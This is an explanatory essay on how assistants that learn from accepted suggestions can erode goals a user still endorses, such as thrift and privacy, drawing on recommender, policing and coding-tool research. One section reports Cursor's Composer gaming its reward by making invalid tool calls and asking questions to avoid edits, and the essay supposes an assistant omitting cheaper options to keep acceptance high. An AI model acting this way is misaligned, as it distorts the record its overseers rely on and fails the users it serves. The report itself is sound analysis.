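# Value drift when an assistant re-weights a user's goals by what the user accepts

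## What happens when an assistant learns a user's goals from accepted suggestions?

AI assistants that shop, plan and schedule for people increasingly adapt to each user. They learn some of what they know from what users tell them, and much of the rest from whether users accept, ignore or reject suggestions. An assistant can use this record, called the acceptance signal, to adjust its goal weights, meaning how much each of the user's goals counts when it chooses what to suggest next. Value drift, in this setting, is a gradual shift in goals that results from these adjustments. The shift may happen in the assistant's model of the user or in the user. The main concern is goals that people affirm but seldom act on, such as saving money or guarding their privacy.

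Suppose a user, Nora, sets up an assistant to buy groceries, book travel and choose apps. She tells it to keep spending down and share as little personal data as possible. When it offers free delivery tomorrow or delivery within the hour for £6, she pays the £6. When it offers one travel app that works without an account and another that reads her contacts and location and fills in every form for her, she chooses the second. About eight times in ten, she accepts the quick option that costs more or collects more data. Nobody has tricked her, and she would still tell a friend who asked that thrift and privacy matter to her.

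Commercial products already have most of the parts of such an assistant. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's shopping research feature asks about the user's budget, draws on memory from earlier chats, and adapts as the user marks products "Not interested" or "More like this". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* describes a feature that makes unrequested suggestions and remembers users' feedback. Both are ordinary products built on the kind of exchange Nora has with her assistant, and neither description is evidence of drift.

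### The cycle

The process has four steps, and it repeats for as long as she uses the assistant.

1. The assistant suggests. It scores each option by how well the option serves Nora's goals, counts each goal according to its weight, and shows her the options that score highest.
2. It observes her response.
3. It updates the goal weights, raising those of goals that her choice served and lowering the others.
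4. It suggests again, using the new weights.

A small calculation shows what the update does. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, treat an assistant's model of its user as a moving average. The same form works for a single goal:

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + λ × latest evidence

Here λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose the weight on thrift starts at 0.5, λ is 0.1, and the evidence is 0.2 because the user chose the cheaper option two times in ten. One update lowers the weight to 0.47. Ten updates on the same evidence lower it to about 0.30, and further updates move it closer to 0.2. Each change is small, and nobody decides that thrift should matter less.

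The fourth step creates a feedback loop, in which suggestions shape the user's behaviour, which then trains the next suggestions. With thrift at 0.30, free delivery may drop off the short list Nora sees, and she cannot accept an option the assistant no longer shows her.

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, a working assistant that runs the whole cycle. Coco watches a user's desktop and decides when to offer help. It scores an offer 1 if the user engages with it and 0 if the user rejects it, then updates itself on the scores. The researchers noticed that an agent that learns only from reactions to its own offers may learn to offer less, and then collect fewer reactions to learn from. So Coco also searches its record for moments when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or called on an AI unprompted, and treats those as missed chances to help.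 Coco learns when to help rather than how much its user's thrift should count, but Nora's assistant would face a version of the same problem, since it gathers evidence only about what it chooses to show.

### Where the update sits

"The assistant updates its goal weights" can describe very different systems, and the weights are not always numbers that someone could look up.

The simplest place to store what an assistant learns about a user is a profile or memory, a set of notes that it consults before it acts. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks a question when an instruction is ambiguous, acts, and rewrites its notes if the user corrects it. In the paper's example, Kate asks for a drink and the assistant brings her a Coke based on its notes. She replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the assistant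 updates the notes. If she gives no feedback, the notes stay the same. Nora's assistant, by contrast, treats silent acceptance as a reason to revise.

An update can also be stored in a ranking model, the component that orders the options. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) reproduces a simplified scoring formula for a social media feed. It weights the predicted probability of a like by one, a comment by three and a share by ten, with a further multiple for expected viewing time and deductions for clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. These predictions are based largely on the past behavior of the user and of other users with similar histories. A shopping assistant built this way would have no entry for thrift. Thrift would affect the ranking only by changing the predicted chance that Nora accepts a suggestion, and its influence could shrink because of what people similar to her tend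 to buy.

Finally, the update can go into the language model itself. One version of Coco trains a small add-on set of parameters for its user, while another rewrites the instructions that steer the model. Companies can also train one model on the responses of many users, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor does with accepted and rejected code suggestions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that training now relies on people's ratings of particular responses, while settings pages also invite users to describe what they want in broad terms. Nora gave her instructions through the settings page, but her evenings of paid delivery reach the model through training.

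Where a change is stored affects how easily someone can find and reverse it. Nora could read a note that says "prefers fast delivery" and delete it. She has no comparable way to inspect a ranking model's predictions or a language model's parameters.

### Why acceptance is an attractive guide

Designers have good reasons to build assistants that learn this way. The signal takes almost no extra effort to collect, since Nora produces it by using the product. Shao and colleagues chose it so that Coco could learn a user's preferred timing without hand-labelled examples or repeated questions. The signal is also plentiful, because Nora may describe her goals once, at set-up, and then respond to several suggestions a day for years.

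An assistant's inferences from a user's choices are often right. If she turns down every recipe with mushrooms, the assistant should stop suggesting mushrooms, even if she never mentioned them. In a week-long trial with ten participants, Shao and colleagues raised Coco's score for judging when people wanted help from 0.199 to 0.515, on a scale where 1 means that it made every wanted offer and no unwanted ones. Choices also carry detail that instructions leave out. For example, a few dozen accepted and rejected deliveries are much better evidence than the instruction "keep spending down" of whether she thinks £6 is too much to pay to save an hour on a weeknight.

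Asking users about their goals also has problems. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) observes that people do not always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. It adds that recommender systems have largely moved away from users' explicit ratings because the ratings were worse at predicting behaviour. This is a real advantage for behavioural data, but a slightly circular one, because past behaviour was judged by how well it predicted future behaviour. That test does not show whether past behaviour also tracks what people want for themselves. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), ratings, rephrased queries and conversation length may all reflect immediate satisfaction and still diverge from long-term values.

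### Choosing, saying and endorsing

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person chooses. The idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version, which is that option X counts as at least as good as Y if the person chose X from a set that also contained Y. Nora chose the £6 delivery when free delivery was available, so her revealed preference is for the £6 delivery. Under this rule, her choice gives no information about options she wasn't offered, which is a problem when the assistant decides what to offer.

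A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Nora's two instructions are stated preferences. Engineers often make nearly the same distinction in different terms. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), for example, separates explicit preferences, which users specify, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour.

An endorsed goal is one the user affirms on reflection, whether or not daily choices serve it. What Nora says is evidence of what she endorses, but it can be misleading or incomplete. She might have typed "privacy matters" because it seemed the responsible thing to type, and she might endorse goals that no set-up screen asked about. Philosophers sometimes count only what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, with no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be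 no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. The standard here is more modest and requires only that Nora actually affirms the goal when she stops to think it over.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" supplies the standard terms for describing someone who endorses a goal but keeps acting against it. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out these terms with page references. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire about which first-order desire should actually lead to action. Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. When he takes the drug, he acts on his own desire but wishes he had acted on a different one.

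Counting the addict's doses would reveal none of this, because the count would be the same for another addict Frankfurt describes, who is delighted with his condition.

Nora is not an addict, and most evenings her £6 purchase is far less dramatic, but her desires have the same structure. She wants dinner soon, and she also wants to be someone who usually chooses the cheaper option. Her acceptance records which desire she acted on, but not whether it was the one she wanted to act on. Brown makes a parallel point about recommender systems with a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, or this one may have caught his eye although he thinks they are a waste of time. He may have hated it and kept watching, or he may not have been watching at all because his spouse was talking to him. The system records the same twelve seconds in every case.

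Nora's £6 purchase also has three possible explanations. She may have calmly judged that an hour was worth the money, which is compatible with thrift and shows the assistant roughly where her limit lies. She may have been tired, and annoyed with herself afterwards. Or she may have stopped caring about money some time ago without noticing. Only the last is a good reason to cut the weight on thrift, but the update rule above cuts it in all three cases.

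### Model drift and user drift

So far, this section has treated the user's goals as fixed while the assistant's model of them changes. But people's goals change too, and the assistant may contribute to that change. Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as causes of each other: people act on what they want, and they also come to want what they are used to doing.

Model drift and user drift can each happen without the other. Model drift is a change in the assistant's goal weights while the user's endorsed goals stay the same. User drift is a change in what the user wants or endorses, caused in part by the assistant.

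| | Nora's endorsed goals stay the same | Nora's endorsed goals change |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal weights stay the same** | No drift. Nora pays for fast delivery through a busy month. Thrift keeps its weight, and she still wants to save. | User drift alone. Thrift keeps its weight, but one-tap ordering becomes a habit, and Nora comes to think small savings are not worth the trouble. |
| **Goal weights change** | Model drift. After months of paid deliveries the assistant cuts the weight on thrift. Nora still wants to save. | Both change. The assistant cuts the weight on thrift and shows fewer cheap options, and Nora gradually stops caring about price. |

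The assistant's weights and the user's goals can both change without anything going wrong. If the assistant began by overestimating Nora's thrift, lowering that weight would be ordinary learning. The problem is movement away from what she endorses. A person's tastes may also shift for reasons unrelated to software. Later in the illustration from Liang and colleagues, Kate has switched from tea to coffee, but the assistant still brings tea because it is following its notes. She belongs in the top right-hand cell, but this is not user drift, because nothing suggests that the assistant changed her mind. The assistant's model of her is out of date. If a designer deliberately kept the assistant bringing tea after she had good reason to switch, that would create reward lock-in, the opposite danger to drift.

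The mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues helps show how the two drifts connect. It represents the user's values as one variable, V, and the assistant's model of those values as another, M. M moves towards V at the learning rate. V changes through random exploration, the influence of other people and experience of the wider world, and is also pulled towards M with a strength that represents the assistant's influence. If V stays fixed, M cannot drift away from it, because the assistant in the mathematical model learns from the user's values themselves. Nora's assistant learns from her acceptances instead, so its model settles on whatever values those acceptances suggest. If the pull on V is also real, Nora's own values will begin to follow a model that was wrong about her. The mathematical model assumes this pull, and experiments are needed to find out whether real assistants exert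 it.

The acceptance signal cannot distinguish the two cells in the bottom row. In both, Nora pays for fast delivery most evenings and the weight on thrift declines, but in only one would she object if someone showed her the new weight. In the other she would not mind, and the assistant would look well matched to her even though it had helped shape the preferences it now matches. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that has shifted to fit the options a person has or sees, and they disagree about when such a preference deserves less respect than the one it replaced.

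After a year of accepted suggestions, Nora's assistant gives thrift much less weight than she asked it to. The central question is how to interpret this drop. The assistant may have learned something true about her that her instructions left out, or it may have mistaken her habits for her goals. It may also have helped to change her goals, in which case we have to ask whether the new ones are still her own.

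## How can a goal lose weight while the user still holds it?

If an assistant counts accepted suggestions and uses the count to decide what to suggest next, a goal can lose almost all its weight in three updates while the user still endorses it as much as before.

### A worked example

Suppose Nora's assistant tracks two goals, thrift and convenience, and starts each at a weight of 0.5. Each suggestion serves one goal, and the assistant divides its suggestions between the goals in proportion to their weights. Nora always accepts 20% of thrift suggestions and 60% of convenience suggestions. After every hundred suggestions, the assistant sets each goal's weight to that goal's share of the suggestions she accepted.

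In the first hundred suggestions, the assistant makes 50 for thrift and 50 for convenience. The user accepts 10 of the thrift suggestions and 30 of the convenience suggestions. Thrift accounts for 10 of the 40 acceptances, so its weight falls to 0.25, and the assistant makes only 25 thrift suggestions in the next round.

| Round | Thrift suggestions | Thrift acceptances | Convenience acceptances | Overall acceptance rate | New weight on thrift |
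|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 54 | 56% | 0.036 |

The rule behind the table is:

new weight on thrift = (w × a) ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

Here w is the current weight on thrift, a is the rate at which Nora accepts thrift suggestions, and b is the rate at which she accepts convenience suggestions. Each update multiplies the ratio of thrift's weight to convenience's weight by a/b, which is one third in this case. The ratio goes from 1:1 to 1:3, 1:9 and 1:27, and keeps shrinking as long as the updates continue.

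The formula doesn't include Nora's endorsement of her goals. Even if she told the assistant every morning that she wants to save money, the weight on saving would still be 0.036 after three rounds unless the assistant treated her statements as evidence. Meanwhile, the share of suggestions she accepts rises from 40% to 56%, so the product would seem to be improving to the company that runs it.

The result depends mostly on the combination of two assumptions. The assistant uses the weight to decide how often to suggest thrift, and it counts acceptances without adjusting for how many suggestions it made. A low weight leads to few suggestions, which can only produce few acceptances, which lower the weight again. If the assistant had kept making 50 suggestions of each kind, thrift would have received 10 of the 40 acceptances in every round, and its weight would have stayed at 0.25. The moving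 average in the first section levelled off because the evidence there did not depend on the weight either.

The size of the gap between the acceptance rates mainly affects how fast the weight falls. If Nora accepted 55% of thrift suggestions and 60% of convenience suggestions, the weight on thrift would still fall to 0.036, but it would take 38 updates instead of three. Mixing some of the old weight into each new one also slows the fall without changing where it ends.

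This rule is invented for illustration, but researchers have studied nearly the same arithmetic in another field. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled a police force that sends one officer each day to one of two districts. The force picks the district at random, with probability proportional to each district's recorded crimes, and records only the crimes the officer finds. They proved that if a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% of the time in the other, the force eventually sends the officer only to the second. If the districts are identical, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and on luck, and the force may never learn that the districts are the same.

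Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on data from Oakland, California. Based on estimates of drug use there, one of two districts should have received about 57% of patrols, but in simulation its share rose to 100%. Their system moves towards this kind of outcome more slowly than Nora's assistant because its records accumulate, whereas the assistant starts a new count each round.

### Low acceptance, rarity and missing data

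Thrift lost weight in the example because Nora accepted a smaller share of the thrift suggestions she was offered. A goal can also lose weight because it seldom comes up, or because the assistant has stopped collecting evidence about it. These causes can look identical in a table of goal weights, although they justify different conclusions about the user.

A low acceptance rate is often evidence about when the assistant made the offer. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) drew on an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In that study, 21 programmers looked back over their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. A model predicted acceptance with 62% accuracy without those labels and 84% with them. Acceptance evidently depends a good deal on whether the programmer is checking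 code, thinking or reading documentation at the time, and the tool's ordinary records contain none of that. If Nora's assistant proposes the cheaper delivery mostly at seven in the evening, her 20% acceptance rate may reflect what she is doing at that hour more than her view of money.

Even when the low acceptance rate does reflect a settled reluctance, the assistant infers too much from it. Someone who rejects four out of five suggestions for saving money probably wants fewer of them, but she may still want the assistant to consider price when it ranks hotels. If a single weight controls both how often the assistant raises a goal and how much the goal counts in a choice, the assistant can't lower one without lowering the other.

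A goal can also lose weight because it rarely comes up, even if the user accepts suggestions that serve it as readily as any others. Suppose that privacy is relevant to 5 of every 100 decisions and convenience to the other 95, and that Nora accepts 60% of suggestions of either kind. Privacy earns 3 acceptances and convenience earns 57, so under the share rule, privacy's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.05 in one update. The new weight accurately reflects how often privacy came up, but it is a poor measure of how much privacy should count when an app asks for her contacts, which is when the assistant will use it. If the weight also determines how often the assistant shows the private option on those five occasions, she will see it about once in 400 decisions.

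Harald Steck of Netflix described a closely related problem in recommender systems with a thought experiment, which *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) takes up. A viewer watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. A system that fills each slot with the film most likely to suit the viewer will recommend only romances, because a romance is always the more likely match. The paper shows that this result depends on what the system maximises. If the system takes into account that the viewer will watch only one film, and so aims to make the best film on the list as good as possible, the ideal list in the paper's example is 70% romance and 30% action. A minority interest therefore disappears only under some objectives, including filling every slot with the option the user is most likely to accept.

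Missing data has its effect only after one of the other causes has pushed a goal down. Psychologists call the general pattern the hot stove effect, which *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) traces to a 2001 paper by Denrell and March. People avoid what has gone badly for them, so they stop trying an option they have underestimated and never find out that they were wrong. Underestimates therefore last much longer than overestimates, which people discover when they try the option again. An assistant samples in the same lopsided way when it offers what it expects the user to accept.

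At a weight of 0.036, an assistant that makes 20 suggestions a week would suggest something thrifty about three times a month. At her usual rate, Nora would accept one of those every seven weeks. If she lost her job and her acceptance rates swapped, the share rule would bring the weight back up from 0.036 to 0.10, 0.25 and then 0.50 over the next three hundred suggestions, or 15 weeks. This recovery is possible only because, under the proportional rule, the assistant never completely stops suggesting thrift. An assistant that drops any goal below some minimum weight would have no way to detect that she had changed.

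Some assistants also let a preference fade when they get no feedback about it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on the user's device and learns from whether the user accepts, rejects or ignores its offers, and from optional ratings and comments. It keeps a separate strength for each of five kinds of preference, including which areas of life the user puts first. One example the paper gives of that kind is putting energy efficiency ahead of convenience, which is close to Nora's instruction. When no recent feedback supports a preference, the assistant multiplies that preference's strength by a decay factor, so old signals weaken and its behaviour drifts back towards what suits users in general.

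Unlike the share rule in the example, the system that Xuan and colleagues built makes the assistant correct itself more strongly after a rejection, and their 34 human participants reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted. Decay is also reasonable, since people change. But a fixed rate of decay suits a preference that comes up daily better than one that comes up twice a year. If weights were multiplied by 0.9 each week, for instance, a correction about privacy would keep about a third of its strength after ten weeks in which privacy didn't come up.

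### Filters and rewards in coding tools

The clearest deployed examples of systems that learn from what users accept are programming tools. A developer wanting a line of code is very different from Nora wanting to save money, so these examples show how the method behaves but are not evidence that any shopping assistant has dropped a user's goal.

Mozannar and colleagues asked when Copilot should stay silent. A suggestion costs the programmer time to read, and it saves time only if the programmer accepts it. They derived a break-even probability of acceptance, below which the tool should show nothing:

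break-even probability = (time to check + waiting time) ÷ (time to write the code unaided − time to edit an accepted suggestion)

With invented figures of 4 seconds for checking, 1 for waiting, 25 for writing and 5 for editing, the break-even point is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Nora's thrift suggestions, at 20%, would be below that, and her convenience suggestions would be well above it. The formula makes sense for code because it measures benefit in the programmer's time. It would make much less sense for thrift, where an accepted suggestion might save £6 or £600, and a refused one can still remind her of something she cares about.

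The researchers tested a filter of this type on past data from 535 programmers. It could hide 53% of the suggestions that Copilot had shown, and programmers had rejected 91% of the ones it hid. The researchers estimate that filtering would raise the acceptance rate on the test data from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect this to be too high. Subtracting the hidden acceptances directly gives about 38%. Either way, the rate rises a lot, but the number of accepted suggestions falls from 22.5 to about 18 for every hundred that Copilot originally showed. According to the paper, GitHub has put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

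GitHub has published similar results for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the change a developer will make next. In tests against the version then in use, one release showed suggestions 24.5% less often and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, developers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total. That may be an excellent trade, because developers had complained of too many interruptions. GitHub trained this model with an AI grader rather than on developers' acceptances, but says it is exploring a version that becomes more aggressive or more restrained with each developer, depending on what they accept, dismiss or ignore.

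A filter that relies on past acceptance can also reinforce its own effects. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a filter that predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. One of its two most important predictors is the proportion of past suggestions the developer accepted. This is sensible and very accurate for code. If an assistant filtered suggestions this way for each goal separately, every thrift suggestion the user refused would make the next one less likely to appear.

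Some developers build the cut-off into training instead. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error to increase the reward it receives. If an accepted suggestion adds r points, a rejected one subtracts c points and making no suggestion scores zero, then a suggestion raises the expected reward only when its chance of acceptance exceeds c ÷ (r + c).

*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) gives reward values for a customer service chatbot that learns when to ask users for information. A successful question scores 2 points, a rejected one loses 1, and most other outcomes score zero. On those values alone, asking breaks even when one third of questions succeed. If we apply the values to Nora as an illustration, a thrift suggestion is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points on average, and a convenience suggestion is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8. An assistant that maximised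 this reward would stop making thrift suggestions altogether rather than gradually make fewer of them.

The chatbot also loses 2 points for being too passive, and that penalty can reverse the conclusion, because −0.4 is better than −2. The penalty for silence therefore matters as much as the penalty for rejection, and so does the ratio between reward and penalty. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) trains an agent with +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, in conversations with a simulated user that always end in one or the other. If such an agent could also stay silent without penalty, it would need a 50% chance of acceptance before it spoke. It would keep making money-saving suggestions, which have a 20% chance, only if the reward for acceptance were more than four times the penalty for rejection. A designer might choose these numbers by considering only how much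 users dislike interruptions, but the numbers also determine whether Nora hears about cheaper options.

Cursor has taken training on users' reactions further than most. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company deploys a version of its model, turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and tests it before release. Cursor first used the method on Tab, which suggests code as people type, and then on Composer, an agent that carries out longer tasks. After the training, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small but real, and they rest on better evidence than a click, since an edit that stays in the code has probably proved useful.

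Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began deliberately making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures. Composer then learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's editing rate would have dropped sharply if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

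Composer had found that it could avoid bad scores by asking clarifying questions instead of making edits that might earn them. Asking for clarification is often the right thing to do, so no single question would have looked like a fault. An assistant that stops mentioning thrift would be doing much the same. The company argues that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because real users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, where a missing edit leaves the task unfinished, but Nora has no unfinished task to alert her when the assistant leaves out a cheaper option.

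Acceptance can also reward the wrong version of a suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues took the correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used a model trained on Copilot data to predict which fragment a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the prompt contained some code, that fragment came from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was the first token, which may be no more than a single word. The researchers caution that Copilot's own behaviour may have influenced the training data. But GitHub describes a similar problem in *The road to better completions*. It had optimised the original Copilot for acceptance, came to think that this could favour lots of short and simple suggestions, and began to measure how many of the accepted characters developers kept.

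For Nora, the equivalent of a one-word completion might be a suggestion to buy cheaper salt. An assistant under pressure to get its thrift suggestions accepted could offer small swaps she would never refuse and not mention the subscription she has stopped using. The weight on thrift would stay high even though she saved almost nothing.

Scoring an assistant on goals as well as acceptances can reveal the gap between them. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in 143 simulated tasks, measuring the share of proposals the user accepts and the share of the user's goals that are fulfilled. In the worked example, abandoning thrift would raise Nora's acceptance rate from 40% to 60%, but the second measure would show that the assistant had given up on one of her two goals.

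### Simulations of the loop

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated recommender systems serving communities of 100 users whose true preferences never changed. Each user picked one item at a time, based partly on preference and partly on how high the system had ranked it. When the researchers trained a recommender once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to normal. When they retrained it repeatedly on the choices it had influenced, choices grew more alike than the users' preferences warranted, and the users gained nothing from it. Users who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most. Because preferences were fixed, the simulation gives an example of behaviour, and the record of it, moving away from what people want.

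*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interests also change. Interest in an item rises a little each time the user clicks on it and falls each time the user sees it without clicking. With 100 items and five on show at a time, every recommender except a random one soon narrowed both its selection and the user's strongest interests to about five items. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests narrowed them faster than the two that had to learn them. Continual random exploration and a steadily growing stock of new items slowed or stopped this narrowing. The user's interests drift because the simulation assumes that clicks affect them this way, and it doesn't test whether real people respond like this.

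In later work, the outcome looks less uniform. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a recommender that treats preferences as fixed while its suggestions change them. Under some conditions it still learns users' preferences correctly, but it can polarise users if it relies too heavily on what has already worked. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated an online shop whose recommender is regularly retrained on the shop's sales. Most of the recommenders tested concentrated purchases on fewer products, but only some made customers more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that how often users follow recommendations mainly affects the starting level of diversity in what they consume and has much less effect on how that diversity changes over time,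 so heavier use does not necessarily mean faster drift.

Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and found that results often conflict. They also point out that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may not reflect what happens on real platforms. The simulations also differ from Nora's case because they follow items, such as films or products, and none includes a goal like thrift that applies to thousands of items. The simulations support the claim that retraining on influenced choices can distort a system's picture of its users, but they don't show how quickly a goal would lose weight in a real assistant.

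### When the weight holds

In theory, the assistant can easily stop the erosion in the worked example by dividing each goal's acceptances by the number of suggestions it made for that goal. Thrift then scores 10 out of 50, 5 out of 25 and 2 out of 10, which is 20% every time. Its weight relative to convenience stays at 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 0.25, however many updates follow. Ensign and colleagues made an equivalent change to their policing model by giving each recorded crime less influence the more often officers visited the district, and their simulations then settled near the true crime rates.

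Counting acceptances per opportunity removes the effect of rarity. Privacy's 3 acceptances out of 5 and convenience's 57 out of 95 are both 60%, so the two goals keep equal weights. For thrift, it stops the slide towards zero but not the first drop from 0.5 to 0.25, because the assistant still measures how much a goal matters by acceptance. It doesn't help a goal for which the assistant no longer makes suggestions, because zero acceptances out of zero suggestions is not a rate.

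Evidence from outside the loop helps with that last problem. In the policing model, residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports reduce the runaway effect but don't eliminate it. Suppose that, for every suggestion the assistant makes, there is a 20% chance that Nora makes an unprompted request for something thrifty and a 60% chance that she makes one for something convenient. If these requests count as much as her acceptances, then by Ensign and colleagues' formula the weight on thrift would settle at about 0.18, which is well above zero but below the 0.25 that unbiased counting would give.

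Context can matter even more than the method of counting. Nora might accept 4 of 80 thrift suggestions about weeknight deliveries and 16 of 20 about holiday bookings, which is 20% overall. If she accepts convenience suggestions 60% of the time in both settings, an assistant that kept separate weights would put thrift at about 0.08 for deliveries and 0.57 for holidays. It would keep offering her fast delivery on weeknights but look for cheaper flights, which may be what she meant when she asked it to keep spending down. A single weight would average the two settings and give thrift too little weight on holidays, where she spends the most money.

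With separate weights, each new context leaves the assistant fewer observations to learn from, and a goal that was already rare appears even less often within each one. The assistant also can't tell from separate weights whether Nora turned down the cheaper weeknight deliveries on reflection or because she was tired.

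## Do people mean the goals they rarely act on?

People may not mean the goals they rarely act on. Suppose Nora typed at set-up that she wanted to be thrifty, but she orders groceries five evenings a week and pays £6 for fast delivery on four of them. That comes to about £1,250 a year, though she can see every charge and free delivery is one tap away. A sceptic would say that she doesn't much care about thrift, and that an assistant that gives it less weight reflects what she wants more accurately than her instructions did.

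The argument is serious because people can say that saving and privacy matter without giving anything up, and most would rather seem careful than careless. Paying £6 does mean giving something up, so it provides information that a declaration doesn't. Nora may also sincerely want to keep spending down and still care more about her evenings. A goal weight works like an exchange rate, and we can learn how many pounds an hour is worth to her from her deliveries but not from "keep spending down". There is also a risk that the designer will decide for her, because an assistant that discounts what she does needs some other picture of what she wants, and the designer's own opinions about money are the easiest to supply.

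The sceptic can add that an endorsed goal is hard to disprove. If neither £1,250 nor £12,500 would count as evidence that Nora doesn't mean it, the claim that she does is empty. Some behaviour has to distinguish people who mean a goal from people who only profess it. Economists have mostly looked at whether people will give something up to change their own future choices.

### Paying to be held to a plan

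In 2003 the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, began offering some customers an account that paid the same 4% interest as their existing one but restricted withdrawals. Customers could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen, except in emergencies such as illness or a death in the family. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe the experiment behind the offer in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They randomly assigned 1,777 current and former customers to three groups. Marketers visited the first group to encourage saving and offer the new account. They encouraged the second group to save too, but offered only the bank's existing accounts. The third group received no visit.

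Of the 710 people who heard the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. Most of them also paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group that had no visit, a difference equal to roughly 81% of what people held at the start. That average includes everyone who turned the account down.

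A customer who was content with her spending would lose by accepting such an account, because she would give up the freedom to withdraw and get nothing in return. So would a customer who was only paying lip service to saving, because the lock would still bind her after the marketer left. The account mainly attracts someone who expects to want the money sooner than she thinks she should have it, and who wants to keep to her plan. She has a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences or how they may change. She has also acted on it by giving up free access to her money, so a sceptic who trusts choices over words can't dismiss it as talk.

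The data on who opened the accounts fit this explanation, at least among women. Ashraf and colleagues had asked everyone to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, then between the smaller sum in six months and the larger one in seven. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account. Among men, the difference was about 5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

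But the experiment supports the average customer's sincerity less strongly than the 81% suggests. About half of those who opened an account never added to the opening deposit. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, concludes in its summary, *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, that the account helped about 10% of the treatment group to save more. The average gain over the group that received only encouragement was not statistically significant, although people offered the lock were 6 percentage points more likely than that group to raise their savings by over a fifth. After two and a half years, the 81% gain had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. Some customers may also have wanted to keep the money from relatives rather than from themselves.

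However, 110 accounts reached the date their owners had chosen within the year, and the owners of 109 of them renewed the lock instead of taking the money. Half of all the accounts held only the minimum of 100 pesos, so many of these owners risked very little by renewing. But a few customers had built up large balances and gave up a higher rate of interest elsewhere to keep them locked.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tried the same kind of account with another Philippine bank, in an experiment with 913 people in low-income areas. Of those offered the account, 42% opened one, and the effect on savings was proportionally similar, but 79% of the new customers made no further deposit. John offered a different group a stricter account, in which customers promised fixed instalments every week or two and chose their own penalty for stopping. This offer raised bank savings by 429 pesos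 on average, compared with 148 for the first account, but 55% of the people who signed up defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

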